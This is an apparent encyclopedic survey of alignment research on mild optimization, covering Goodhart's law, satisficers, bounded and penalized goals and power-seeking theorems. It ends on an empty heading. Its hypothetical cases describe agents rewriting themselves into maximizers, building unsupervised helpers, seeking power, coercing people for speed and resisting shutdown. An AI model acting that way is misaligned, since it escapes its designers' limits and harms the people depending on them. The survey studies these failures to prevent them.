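# Mild optimization on the Alignment Forum: the proposals and the disputes over them

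## What mild optimization means and why it was proposed

Mild optimization, also called "soft optimization" among other names, is the idea that an AI system should pursue its goal without searching for the most extreme way to achieve it. The usual illustration comes from *Mild optimization*, an entry in Arbital, a wiki on AI alignment that the discussion forum LessWrong later absorbed. If a user asks a very capable AI to paint one car pink, a mild optimizer does so and stops, while a system that optimizes without restraint might go on to fill galaxies with pink cars because each bit of extra effort still raises its score by a tiny amount.

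Discussions of mild optimization use terms from decision theory. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Because an action usually has several possible outcomes, its expected utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by probability. If a pink car has a utility of 1 and anything else 0, a plan with a 90% chance of producing a pink car has an expected utility of 0.9. A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation it may face. A maximizer is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility.

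Designers cannot write down everything they care about, so they give the agent a measurable stand-in, the proxy utility U. The true utility V is what they actually want. The case for mild optimization starts from the difference between U and V.

### Why hard optimization of a proxy goes wrong

LessWrong (2020) defined mild optimization as an approach to mitigating Goodhart's law in AI alignment. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart and is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". LessWrong's *Goodhart's Curse* gives the example of IBM, which once paid its programmers per line of code. Lines of code were never a perfect guide to productivity, and they become a worse one once programmers earn money by adding lines.

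Part of the trouble is statistical. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. In its simplest case, which the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options each have a true value of zero, and the random errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, but it is highest only because its error is, so whoever picks that option gets 0.85 less than estimated on average. With 30 options the shortfall is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011). The effect shrinks when the options differ in true value, as Smith and Winkler confirmed in a 2007 correction to their figures.

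Disappointment alone would be harmless if the agent still chose the best option. Often it doesn't. LessWrong's entry imagines ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them carry noise with a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, with noise of $100. The highest estimate will probably belong to one of the bad five. The entry stops there, but its figures are enough to compare three ways of choosing (the averages below are approximate and assume normally distributed, independent errors):

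| Way of choosing | Chance of a bad action | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the ten at random | 50% | −$5 |
| At random from the five highest estimates | 38% | −$1.50 |
| The highest estimate | 90% | −$17 |

Choosing the option with the highest estimate does much worse here than choosing blindly, while a moderate preference for high estimates does better than both. This result depends on which estimates are wrong. If all ten were equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate would still be the best bet, though its value would be overestimated. Scott Garrabrant calls the case where the proxy equals the true goal plus noise "regressional" Goodhart, and in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) he advises anyone who faces only that problem to choose the option with the largest proxy value.

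Unequal noise also has a remedy that doesn't involve mildness. Smith and Winkler proposed treating each estimate as evidence and combining it with a prior, an expectation about how valuable such options tend to be. Suppose the agent's prior centres on zero with a standard deviation of $20. The best-looking of the five bad actions will show an estimate of about $96 on average. If the agent knows that the noise in this estimate is $100, it should cut the estimate to under $4, while the best-looking good action keeps nearly all of its $12. The agent now usually chooses well. But if it wrongly believes that the noise is $2 everywhere, the $96 shrinks only to about $95 and the agent chooses the bad action again. The correction is therefore only as good as the agent's knowledge of its own errors. According to LessWrong, a search over a very large space of options will also tend to find any flaws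 in the prior and the noise estimates.

The more serious failure is extremal Goodhart, where the link between U and V breaks at extreme values of U. Garrabrant's example is that taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, stood 8'11" because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. In Garrabrant's mathematical version, U and V are positively correlated, but only points inside a large circle around the origin are feasible. Someone draws points at random and keeps the one with the highest U. V rises along with U when there are only a few draws, but with enormously many, the selected point is at the edge of the circle where U is largest, and V there is about zero despite the correlation.

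*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes two ways a proxy that works in ordinary cases can fail in extreme ones. The proxy may be a simplification that fits only the ordinary range, such as a straight line through data that curve further out. Or the relationship between proxy and goal may change beyond some threshold, as when a wind gauge reads systematically low in winds stronger than it was designed for. The paper models this second case by setting the goal equal to the measure plus one constant below the threshold and a different constant above it. Someone who has only seen ordinary winds has no data on the second constant.

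Mild optimization clearly applies to extremal Goodhart. Garrabrant's advice for that case is to choose an option with a high proxy value, but not one so high that it leads far outside the domain in which people learned the proxy. *“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?* states the underlying hope that a moderate increase in the proxy will bring a moderate increase in the true utility, as long as the AI does not apply too much optimization power.

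Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), coined "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse. An agent that strongly optimizes U, a proxy for the true value V, will in effect select for places where U exceeds V. This happens even without ill will, and it gets worse as agents become more capable, because they search a larger space and find smaller loopholes.

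An obvious reply is to have the AI treat U as an uncertain estimate of V and keep learning, but this protects people only while the uncertainty lasts. In the example from LessWrong's entry, designers define human values by some reference to human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it is uncertain what the definition implies, so a human shouting "stop" counts as evidence. Later it scans a brain and resolves the uncertainty. If the optimum under the designers' definition turns out to be "feed humans heroin", the shouting no longer gives the AI any information relevant to its goal.

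According to the same entry, nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse, so it is unclear how far this reasoning generalizes. If the proxy and the goal follow a joint normal distribution with no boundary, picking the highest proxy value remains the best strategy. The argument for mild optimization therefore rests on the judgement, which seems reasonable but is unproven, that the proxies people give to powerful AI systems will have extremal flaws, or errors that nobody has estimated correctly.

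Mildness also doesn't eliminate the selection effect. A commenter on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* (2019) objected that it only reduces the bias behind the optimizer's curse. The middle row of the table above supports this, since the moderate chooser still picks a bad action 38% of the time. A flawed definition of mildness could also leave a loophole that allows a lot of optimization.

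### Low impact and limited goals

Mild optimization is easy to confuse with low impact, a related proposal that penalizes an agent for side effects. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced a research agenda, mild optimization limits the resources that a system puts into a decision, whereas an impact measure limits how much change the system decides to cause.

An agent can take the goal of low impact to extremes. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky et al., 2016) describes an agent that must build a house while changing the world as little as possible. A crude impact measure would count the changes in the lives of a family that moves in, so the agent could improve its score by keeping the family out. In another of the paper's examples, a system uses all its resources to prevent bystanders from noticing it. A mild agent would stop reducing its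 impact once it was reasonably low, so a subtle flaw in the impact measure would be less likely to matter.

The other related idea is a goal with a maximum utility. Suppose the utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so extra pink cars add nothing. Arbital explains that a maximizer would still not stop after the first car, because it can never be completely certain that the car is pink, and it ranks a plan with a 0.9999 probability of success above one with a 0.999 probability. The cap applies to the utility of an outcome, but the maximizer ranks plans by expected utility, which can keep rising towards 1. If using more energy always raises the probability slightly, the agent will use all the energy it can reach. Taylor and colleagues make the same point with a system told to make only 1,000 paperclips, which devotes everything it has to making sure of the count and checking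 its sensors for faults.

Arbital recommends using all three together. An agent that has a small, achievable goal and a penalty on impact, and optimizes both mildly, seems much more likely to paint the car and stop. Each measure could help even if the others were flawed.

### Whether a mild agent stays mild

A capable enough agent may be able to rewrite its own code or build other agents. Whether the rewritten or new agents are also mild depends on two properties that sound alike.

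A decision rule is reflectively consistent if it permits an agent that uses it to build another agent that uses the same rule. Reflective stability is a stronger condition. The Alignment Forum's *Reflective stability* defines an agent as reflectively stable in some regard if it will build only successors that think similarly in that regard.

A paperclip maximizer's goal is stable under ordinary circumstances, because a successor with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. A satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set threshold, is consistent because its rule permits another satisficer, but it is not stable because the rule also permits a maximizer that can be expected to reach the threshold. Some rules are not even consistent. According to the Alignment Forum, an agent that follows causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they cause, would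 approve only successors that follow a different theory.

Arbital calls stability the key subproblem of mild optimization because a capable agent may find that building a maximizer is an easy way to do its job. A limit on the agent's own effort doesn't prevent this. Arbital compares the agent to a very intelligent person who gets lazy and builds an AI to do the work. Building the AI takes only a bounded amount of effort but may release an unbounded amount of optimization. The designers need a rule that doesn't count "build a hard optimizer" as a mild plan, though it might allow "build an equally mild optimizer".

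The boundary is hard to draw because extra optimization also comes in small pieces. Even a thermostat pushes one part of its environment towards a particular state. At many steps in the agent's reasoning, taking the highest-ranked candidate is as easy as taking a random high-ranked one. The Arbital entry would also count against the agent any optimizing process that arises as a side effect of its work. The entry describes such phenomena as hard to exhibit in the machine learning of its time, and expects most progress to come from theory about agents with unlimited computing power.

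### Mildness in the goal or in the rule for choosing

Designers can build mildness into an agent's goal, for instance by making utility fall once a quantity passes its target, and then let the agent maximize that goal. Or they can leave the goal alone and change how the agent chooses, so that it no longer takes the top-ranked option.

A maximizer has reason to preserve its goal, so mildness built into the goal should survive self-modification about as well as the paperclip maximizer's goal of making paperclips. But the agent still maximizes, so it exploits any flaw in the goal's definition, as the 0-or-1 car painter does. Mildness in the rule removes the push to exploit those flaws, but nothing in the goal then gives the agent a reason to keep the rule. The Alignment Forum lists finding a better rule as an open problem called "other-izer": something other than maximizing, satisficing or meliorizing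 (replacing the current plan whenever a better one turns up) that suits an agent with limited resources. Ideally, the rule would be reflectively stable and have an adjustable setting for how hard the agent optimizes. Taylor and colleagues hoped that the two approaches might meet, with the right assumptions about hidden harms making mild choice the best way to serve the goal itself.

### How the discussion developed

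The earliest post on LessWrong's *Mild optimization* page is Muehlhauser's introduction to the optimizer's curse, from September 2011. A month later, Stuart Armstrong posted "Satisficers want to become maximisers", and its title became the standard objection to satisficing. In 2015 and 2016, Jessica Taylor described the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the best fraction of a set of acceptably safe actions.

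MIRI's agenda followed in July 2016. Taylor was its first author, and mild optimization was one of its eight research areas, on which MIRI planned to spend about half its research time. Taylor and colleagues observed that many AI systems of the day were mild only because they lacked the resources to optimize harder, and that nobody yet knew how to measure optimization well enough to penalize too much of it. They suggested testing methods on video games with exploitable glitches, to find ones that score well without using the glitches.

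Most of the work over the next few years concerned quantilizers. Linda Linsefors proposed a penalty on time in January 2019. In January 2023 Jeremy Gillen argued in "Soft optimization makes the value target bigger" that softer optimization leaves more room for error in the goal. Infrafunctions, which score an option by the lowest value that any utility function in a set assigns it, date from the same year. That October Clément Dumas and Jobst Heitzig published a learning algorithm for agents with aspirations, which are target values that an agent tries to meet but not exceed. A series on aspiration-based designs followed in April 2024. In 2025 Roland Pihlakas argued for homeostatic goals, which require an agent to keep several quantities near their set points, much as a body regulates its temperature.

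## Satisficers and the argument that they become maximizers

A satisficer doesn't need more expected utility than its threshold, so it looks like a natural design for a mild agent. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, starts from an agent whose utility equals the number of paperclips and whose threshold is 9. Once this agent is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it doesn't need to make more or keep recounting the ones it has.

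Armstrong's worry is about a satisficer that can rewrite its own code. He compares two versions of an agent that differ only in how they choose. The maximizing version always takes the decision with the highest expected utility. The satisficing version sometimes takes a different one and loses some expected utility by doing so. Writing E for the expected value,

E(U, if the agent maximizes U) ≥ E(U, if the agent satisfices U).

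A satisficer that has found a complicated strategy for reaching its threshold could instead turn itself into a maximizer and let the maximizer choose the strategy. The maximizer would do at least as well. This rewrite is simple for a self-improving agent, so Armstrong expects the satisficer to do this. He concludes that people should assume satisficers are about as dangerous as maximizers, unless somebody has programmed very good criteria that rule out every variant of this trick.

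The inequality is hard to dispute. A commenter objected that satisficers may prefer safer strategies, such as passing up a lottery ticket that is worth more on average than it costs. Armstrong replied that this caution is what makes the satisficer worse at maximizing expected utility. He allowed one exception, when other agents penalize an agent for being a maximizer. Another commenter suggested that a satisficer might make modest demands instead of trying to take over the world, since trying to take over would arouse opposition. But a competent maximizer can work that out too, so the exception matters only if others can tell maximizers from satisficers.

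The remaining steps are weaker. The inequality shows that wherever a satisficing version would reach the threshold, a maximizing version would too, so the threshold rule permits the rewrite. But the agent would want the rewrite only if it preferred easy plans, and the definition doesn't include that preference. The rewrite may not be easy either. Another commenter on Armstrong's post described satisficing as optimization that accounts for all the resources it uses, including those spent on calculation, and argued that such an agent would stay as it is because it knows what resources maximizing would take.

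### Sally on the game show

A LessWrong user called BruceyB came up with a case in which a satisficer has a positive reason to change. Sally the Satisficer has a threshold of 9 paperclips and goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows that she will accept the 9 because they meet her target. The table compares this with two other ways she might behave after winning (the middle row is an addition to BruceyB's example):

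| What Sally does if she wins the toss | Average prize after winning | Expected prize before the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the first acceptable offer | 9 | 8.5 |
| Picks between 9 and 10 at random | 9.5 | 8.75 |
| Holds out for the best offer, as a maximizer would | 10 | 9 |

Only the last row reaches her threshold, so before the toss Sally's own rule requires her to change the kind of agent she is. Armstrong liked the example and added it to his post as a case where rewriting is "the only good strategy". That goes slightly too far, because becoming a maximizer is one of several changes that would work. Sally could also bind herself to refuse the 9 and otherwise stay a satisficer.

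The problem arises because Sally makes decisions one at a time. Before the toss, she judges the whole game. After winning it, she judges only the two offers and ignores the 8 paperclips she might have received. Updateless decision theory, which is popular on LessWrong, avoids this by having an agent choose a complete policy in advance and stick to it whatever it later learns. An updateless Sally compares two policies: accepting the 9 paperclips, with an expected value of 8.5, and refusing them, with an expected value of 9. Only refusing meets the threshold, so she refuses without needing to rewrite herself. Armstrong concluded that such a satisficer already behaves as a maximizer in many situations. If it had limited reasoning power and wasn't sure it could work out every policy in advance, it might still rewrite itself as a precaution.

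But it doesn't always behave as a maximizer. If Sally's threshold were 8.5, both policies would meet it and she could follow either. More generally, a commenter noted that an updateless satisficer can still use its original tie-breaking rule whenever several strategies meet the threshold. The game show therefore creates pressure to maximize only when the target is hard to reach. A designer can avoid that pressure by setting an easy target, though the rule still permits the rewrite.

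The example also explains a disagreement about terms. The Arbital entry on LessWrong calls satisficing reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. In *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*, Armstrong (2017) denies that it is even consistent, because a satisficer will sometimes prefer to become a maximizer. The two claims are about different agents. The satisficer in the Arbital entry may carry out any *policy* with an expected utility of at least 0.95, like the updateless Sally. A successor with the same information and the same rule would also choose a policy that passes, so the agent can approve of it. Armstrong's claim fits a satisficer that decides step by step, like the original Sally, who has to reject a successor that uses her own rule.

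### A threshold on the average or a cap on each outcome

Several people in the 2011 thread were thinking of a different satisficer. One of them wrote the two definitions side by side. Armstrong's agent cares about min(E[paperclips], 9), so it works out the average first and ignores anything above 9. The alternative is E[min(paperclips, 9)], which ignores every paperclip after the ninth in each possible outcome and only then takes the average. The commenter tested them on a gamble with a 10^−100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips, which is worth ten paperclips on average:

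| Option | Expected paperclips | Does it meet a threshold of 9? | Expected utility with a cap of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine paperclips for certain | 9 | Yes | 9 |
| A 90% chance of ten paperclips | 9 | Yes | 8.1 |
| A 10^−100 chance of 10^101 paperclips | 10 | Yes | Practically 0 |

The threshold agent accepts all three options, including a gamble that will almost certainly produce nothing, while the capped agent takes the nine certain paperclips. The commenter considered an ordinary maximizer a poor replacement for the capped agent because it would take the gamble.

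The capped agent has no reason to rewrite itself on the game show either. It values ten paperclips at 9, so the game is worth 8.5 to it whichever offer it takes. However, it is a maximizer from the start, and it keeps trying to become more certain that it has reached its cap, just like the agent that can never be sure enough that its car is pink.

Another commenter argued that Armstrong had assumed his conclusion. If an agent is satisfied at some point, its utility function should include that. By leaving satisfaction out, Armstrong had given his satisficer a maximizer's goal plus an outside restraint that it would drop as soon as it could. The commenter compared this to modelling an honest man as someone who wants as much money as possible and can switch off the law whenever he likes. The commenter suggested a utility equal to the expected number of paperclips, capped at 9, which would leave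 the agent indifferent to becoming a maximizer. Another suggestion was a utility of 1 if the expected number lies between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. A maximizer would overshoot that range, so this agent would prefer to stay as it is.

Armstrong answered that this was just a maximizer with a bounded utility function, and that their remaining disagreement was about wording. He said that satisficers as he defined them tend to become maximizers, while those the commenter described already are maximizers. The commenter agreed. But Armstrong's answer doesn't fit the commenter's formulas, because both apply to the *expected* number of paperclips, while a utility function assigns values to outcomes. A coin toss between 0 and 20 paperclips averages 10, which is inside the band, though both possible results fall outside it. No maximizer of expected utility could rate the coin toss above both of its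 possible results. The agent with the band was new, and Armstrong came back to it in 2017. The formula that levels off at 9 is equivalent to the old threshold, and Sally would still want to rewrite herself under it.

The order of averaging and cutting off also matters when an agent has several targets. A commenter suggested that such an agent would be safer, because the more things it must keep at an acceptable level, the harder it is to neglect something its designers forgot. The reply was that two targets can be reduced to one by measuring how far each quantity is above its target and requiring the smaller margin to be positive on average. This is stricter than requiring each quantity to exceed its target on average. Suppose a coin toss puts one quantity 3 above its target and the other 1 below, or the reverse. Each quantity exceeds its target by 1 on average, so the agent meets both targets,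 but the smaller margin is always −1. An agent with several separate targets is therefore a different design from one with the combined target, though it may still meet them by building a maximizer.

### Satisfied agents and their helpers

A simple objection in the 2011 thread was that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change. The reply was that becoming a maximizer would itself meet the requirement, while staying a satisficer might not. If staying a satisficer were always enough, the agent would never get anything done. The objection applies once the satisficer is above its threshold, but the reply applies earlier, before it does its task. It has the most reason to consider rewriting itself then, because it doesn't yet have a plan that is good enough.

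One commenter argued that a satisficer should care about staying satisfied, so it would prefer 20 certain paperclips to a 90% chance of an astronomical number, because the gamble might leave it below its threshold later. But a plain satisficer only needs an action that is acceptable now, and both options are. Designers could add a requirement that its expected utility never drop below the threshold. Someone in the thread replied that the agent would then blind itself or switch itself off once it was satisfied, because its estimate cannot fall if it receives no new information.

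Another commenter thought Armstrong had focused on the wrong danger. A satisficer may never want to become a maximizer, but a simple way to reach its target will often be to build a maximizing helper that gathers resources. The helper may keep running, with nobody in charge of it, after the satisficer has reached its target. This objection is stronger than the original because it also applies to an agent that cannot change its own code and to the capped agent, which loses nothing if the helper keeps making paperclips after it has nine. The helper doesn't need to be a maximizer, either. Another comment describes a satisficer that builds a self-copying paperclip machine, which is nowhere near a maximizer but is still extremely dangerous.

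Shutting down the first agent wouldn't solve this, because its helpers would also have to stop. Tyler's *Stopping Superintelligence* discusses how to build a very capable agent that doesn't object when people switch it off. Before switching it off, designers could put the agent into a quiet phase, in which it gains utility only if its earlier activities have ended. That would give it a reason to build helpers it can call off. The designers would still have to define what counts as a helper, and whether that includes every program the agent has written or every person it has persuaded. One participant in the 2011 thread concluded that making a satisficer safe is probably as hard as writing a safe utility function.

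### What a threshold leaves undecided

In March 2015 Armstrong revised his view. He now argued that becoming a maximizer is just one of many things a satisficer might do, because a threshold determines which plans are acceptable but not which of them the agent will choose. In his example, an agent needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could just press the button, turn itself into a maximizer that presses the button, or send out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese and press the button afterwards.

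*Defining a limited satisficer* (Armstrong, 2015) argues that designers have to define and program the behaviour people usually expect of a satisficer, which is to do the minimum and leave the rest of the world alone. A commenter on the post showed that this behaviour could be built into the order in which the satisficer considers possible solutions. That order, together with the utility function and the threshold, determines what the satisficer does, because it takes the first solution that passes. A well-behaved satisficer considers solutions in increasing order of effort and harmful side effects. If the task is to adjust the light in a room, it considers the curtains early, a satellite that blocks the sun much later, and a mission to destroy the sun so late that it almost certainly never gets there.

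In this model, the mildness comes almost entirely from the search order. If the order is strict, the agent is in effect minimizing effort and side effects subject to reaching the threshold, which brings back the problem of taking low impact to extremes. The commenter suggested an order in which effort only *generally* rises, mainly to keep the computation simple. A plan that takes little effort may also be harmful. Someone else noted that "make 10 paperclips" and "make 10 paperclips and kill all humans" may be nearly equally easy, in which case the satisficer may choose whichever its search finds first. Armstrong agreed and said this was why he wanted to penalize such additions directly.

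Armstrong tried to do that without listing everything humans care about. Let S(u) be a satisficer for some utility u, and imagine many other agents that each maximize some other utility v. He proposed that these agents should gain little by changing S(u)'s goal to v or by trading with it, and that S(u)'s existence should have little effect on how much v they expect. S(u) should also give no effective help to an agent that maximizes u and no effective resistance to one that minimizes it. A commenter argued that this last demand conflicts with a fixed threshold, because S(u) will use everything it has to defend its target if a u-minimizer threatens it. Armstrong replied that he wasn't using a fixed threshold. He wanted the agent to choose a reasonable target after looking at how hard the problem is, as people do.

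Armstrong's *Creating a satisficer* (2015) proposes a construction based on the list, using two further agents. A designer, which wants high u and low v, builds the satisficer without knowing what u or v will be. A verifier, which wants high v and cares very slightly about u, can veto the design. The designer will avoid anything that raises v, and the verifier will veto anything that lowers it. Since v could be almost anything, the satisficer should bring u close to its maximum, which Armstrong assumes is easy, and leave almost everything else alone.

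Jessica Taylor objected that something could destroy what humans value without changing the expected value of any v on the designer's list. If none of these utilities refers to minds, lobotomizing everyone wouldn't directly change any of them. Armstrong answered that removing human opposition would make it much easier to maximize almost any v, so the verifier would detect the change. Taylor then described a design that gets around this by picking a utility function at random from a weighted mixture, in which some functions favour each v and some oppose it, and letting an agent with that utility function take over the world. The designer can adjust the weights so that almost every v keeps the expected value it had before, even though the agent that takes over almost certainly has goals unlike human ones. Small changes in *expected* values therefore don't guarantee a small impact, which is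 a serious problem for the proposal.

### An agent with a lower and an upper bound

A satisficer can become a maximizer because its rule sets a minimum expected utility but no maximum. *Agents that don’t become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2017) describes this using a function f of the expected utility. For a satisficer, f is 0 below the threshold and 1 at or above it, so f never falls as expected utility rises. Whatever a maximizer would choose is therefore acceptable to a satisficer. This no longer holds if f rises and then falls.

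The simplest such agent is the doubly bounded satisficer, which tries to keep its expected utility between a lower bound q and an upper bound r. Armstrong works through several intervals in a small example. The agent will see two numbers, x and y, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and must take one of them as its utility. If the interval is a narrow one around 1/2, choosing blindly is acceptable because it yields 1/2 on average. Always taking the larger number is not, because it yields 2/3 on average, which is above the upper bound.

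Another of his policies takes the larger number when both are above 1/2 and chooses at random otherwise. Armstrong gives its expected utility as 19/48, but this must be a slip, since the policy can't do worse than choosing blindly. Both numbers are above 1/2 a quarter of the time, and the larger then averages 5/6. Half the time only one is above 1/2, and a random choice averages 1/2. In the remaining quarter it averages 1/4. The total is

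1/4 × 5/6 + 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 25/48.

Armstrong's point holds if the interval around 25/48 is narrow. The policy is then acceptable, and no natural utility function would lead a maximizer to follow it. When the agent chooses at random between a number above 1/2 and one below it, it treats the two as equally good. If every high number is as good as every low one, all high numbers are equally good, and the agent would have no reason to take the larger of two high numbers.

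In a second example, the agent ends up with circular preferences. It has actions worth 0, 5 and 10 and wants its expected utility to be between 4 and 6. Somebody will remove one action at random, and the agent must decide beforehand which it would pick from each remaining pair. Only two of the eight possible sets of choices work. One takes 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0, which averages 5, and the other is the exact reverse. The remaining six sets each rank the three actions without a circle, but their averages all fall outside the range.

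So this agent doesn't become a maximizer of U, at least not directly. Armstrong acknowledges that it isn't much use otherwise. When a commenter asked what would stop it from increasing its intelligence and resources in order to stay in range, he answered that nothing would, though it isn't required to do so. A plan with a 90% chance of achieving the maximum and a 10% chance of achieving nothing satisfies a range of 0.8 to 1. The agent can therefore follow an extreme plan with some deliberate inefficiency mixed in, which he didn't consider "really any better" than a satisficer. If it can't modify itself first, the agent may also avoid information, because learning more could push its expectation out of the range. Armstrong called the design highly unstable and expected it to turn into something else quickly. Later work on aspirations kept the idea of making an expectation equal a target value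 and added safeguards.

### Why satisficers may seek power anyway

In 2021 Alex Turner argued that satisficers tend to seek power even if they neither turn into maximizers nor build them. His satisficer picks at random, with equal chances, from all the outcomes it could bring about, or all the lotteries over outcomes, whose expected utility reaches the threshold.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the idea with the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and get killed by a ghost, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A maximizer chooses death in the two cases where death is worth 10 and survives in the other four.

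The same count applies to Turner's satisficer. With a threshold of 5, it always survives in the two cases where death is worth 0, and survives half the time in the other four. Its average chance of survival over the six cases is two in three, the same as the maximizer's. With a threshold of 0, it accepts every outcome and also survives two times in three. Lowering the threshold changes the risk of death in individual cases but not the average, because two of the three outcomes require survival.

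Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule "retargetable" if changing a parameter, such as the utility function, can redirect its choice from one set of outcomes to another. Power here means being able to reach many different outcomes. If the outcomes that require power contain n separate copies of those that don't, then for every utility function that steers the agent away from power, at least n rearranged versions steer it towards power. This holds for any rule that depends only on expected utilities, which would include a doubly bounded satisficer that picks at random within its range. The agent must be able to steer towards the outcome it has picked. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random.

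The result counts utility functions. It doesn't give the probability that any real system will seek power, because designers don't rearrange utilities at random. They tend to write goals that are simple in some way, and many of the rearranged versions would never occur to anyone, yet the theorem requires those versions to be among the goals the agent could have been given. It also requires the larger set of outcomes to contain proper copies of the smaller one, so having more outcomes isn't enough by itself. Turner and Tadepalli don't see how to apply their theorem to, for example, environments with infinitely many states that the agent can only partly observe, and they write that their results don't prove anyone will build power-seeking AI. Thorstad goes further in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, arguing that theorems of this type fail to establish the kind of instrumental convergence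 (the idea that agents with very different goals will all pursue power) on which the case for existential risk from AI depends.

The assumption that matters most for satisficers is that they pick at random among acceptable options. Turner's later post about the paper includes satisficers among the designs it covers, but only "as I formalized them". An agent that goes through its options from least to most effort and takes the first acceptable one would try the curtains before the satellite, whatever its utility function. Its choice depends on effort as well as expected utility, so the theorem for rules based on expected utility alone doesn't cover it. Turner suggests avoiding the problem by building in a bias towards outcomes that don't require power, for example by having the agent imitate human behaviour. But such a bias makes an agent harder to redirect, and he and Tadepalli expect the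 most useful learning algorithms to be those that people can easily redirect between tasks.

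## Goals with time penalties, target levels and diminishing returns

Another way to make an agent mild is to change its goal so that extreme plans score worse than moderate ones. The agent still maximizes, so its mildness depends on whether the goal penalizes every form of extreme plan, including plans in which another AI does the work.

### A penalty on time

In January 2019, Linda Linsefors proposed an agent that maximizes

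U(T) − λT.

T is the time at which the agent finishes, counted from when it starts to optimize. U(T) is a bounded utility that depends only on the state of the world at time T, and λ is a positive number that the designers choose. The agent picks T as part of its plan. Linsefors didn't want designers to fix T, because they can't know in advance when further work will stop being worthwhile.

Suppose an agent's utility U is 1 if a car is pink and 0 otherwise, and each hour of work subtracts λ = 0.01 from its score. After five hours, the agent is 99% sure that the car is pink. Another hour of checking would raise this to 99.9%, which adds 0.009 to its expected utility but subtracts 0.01 for the time, so it stops. Without the penalty, it would keep checking. The agent will also never plan to work for longer than (U_max − U_min)/λ, which is 100 hours here, because any longer plan would score less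 than stopping at once.

However, the agent can't be completely sure that T has passed. Only the possible worlds in which it hasn't passed still affect the score, so the agent keeps optimizing for those worlds and behaves more and more strangely as they become less likely. Linsefors therefore suggested adding a term to the goal for the probability that the AI is off at time T. She knew of no good objective definition of "off", so hers relies on human judgement. The AI counts as off only if people at the start would agree, if they could see the state of the world at time T, that the AI, its subagents and its successors were all off. She also suggested requiring them to agree that the world was not significantly worse, or in greater danger, than before.

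One commenter asked how anyone could set λ safely, and another noted that a large enough λ makes the AI safe but useless. With a penalty of 1 per hour, the agent in the example would refuse any job that takes more than an hour.

The penalty also rewards haste. One commenter imagined an agent that scores 1 if a certain widget exists. Ordering the parts normally would take weeks, so the agent might hack nuclear weapons and hold the world to ransom to make the factory's staff work without a break. Or it might build self-copying nanotechnology, with no reason to make sure that it was non-toxic or had an off switch. Requiring the world to be "OK" helps with some of these cases, but the same commenter pointed out that a world can look fine at time T and still contain something that goes wrong later, such as false physics data that lead people to run a catastrophic experiment.

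Another commenter objected that the agent isn't mild at all, because it still searches all plans and all values of T for the best combination. The penalty limits how long the agent works but not how hard it searches during that time. Linsefors herself didn't expect it to do much about side effects that nobody had tried to specify.

### A penalty on thinking

Megan Kinniment's *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* (2022) applies the penalty to the agent's search. An embedded agent's thinking is a physical part of the world it acts in, as with a program running on a chip, so its goal can refer to that thinking. For instance, the goal can subtract some utility for each unit of computation.

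Kinniment illustrates the effect with a slot machine that prints tickets. Each ticket costs c and shows a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The player can stop at any point and cash in the best ticket so far. If that ticket shows b, the next one will beat it with probability 1 − b, and by (1 − b)/2 on average when it does. One more ticket is therefore worth (1 − b)²/2, and the player should stop once this is less than c, which means once

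b > 1 − √(2c).

A player who only wants the highest expected payoff thus behaves like a satisficer, with a threshold that depends on the cost. The table applies the formula to four costs:

| Cost of a ticket | Player stops at a ticket above | Average number of tickets bought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 |

An agent that is penalized for evaluating strategies has the same problem. Its mildness depends on the size of the penalty relative to the stakes. If the prizes are a hundred times bigger and a ticket still costs 0.005, the player buys 100 tickets instead of 10. The agent's threshold, like an ordinary satisficer's, also doesn't rule out dangerous strategies. Kinniment suggests, though, that the agent's mildness might be reflectively stable by default because it is still a maximizer, whereas a satisficer's mildness is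 not.

The model also assumes that the agent draws strategies at random, incurs a fixed penalty for each draw and knows how the strategies' values are distributed. Real agents would be uncertain about the value of thinking further, and estimating it would also use computation. Kinniment calls her arguments rough and warns that the effects of a penalty may not be as simple or as safe as encouraging satisficing.

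Machine learning already has simple versions of such a penalty. In adaptive computation time, which Alex Graves developed for recurrent neural networks, the network's output determines how likely it is to continue computing, and training penalizes the time it takes. A penalty on a real agent would probably also cover the computation needed to carry out a plan. The agent would then favour simpler plans as well as shorter searches, and designers couldn't easily adjust one effect without the other. The agent might sometimes switch itself off, when the penalty for any more computation would exceed the gain.

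### Helpers that cost the agent little

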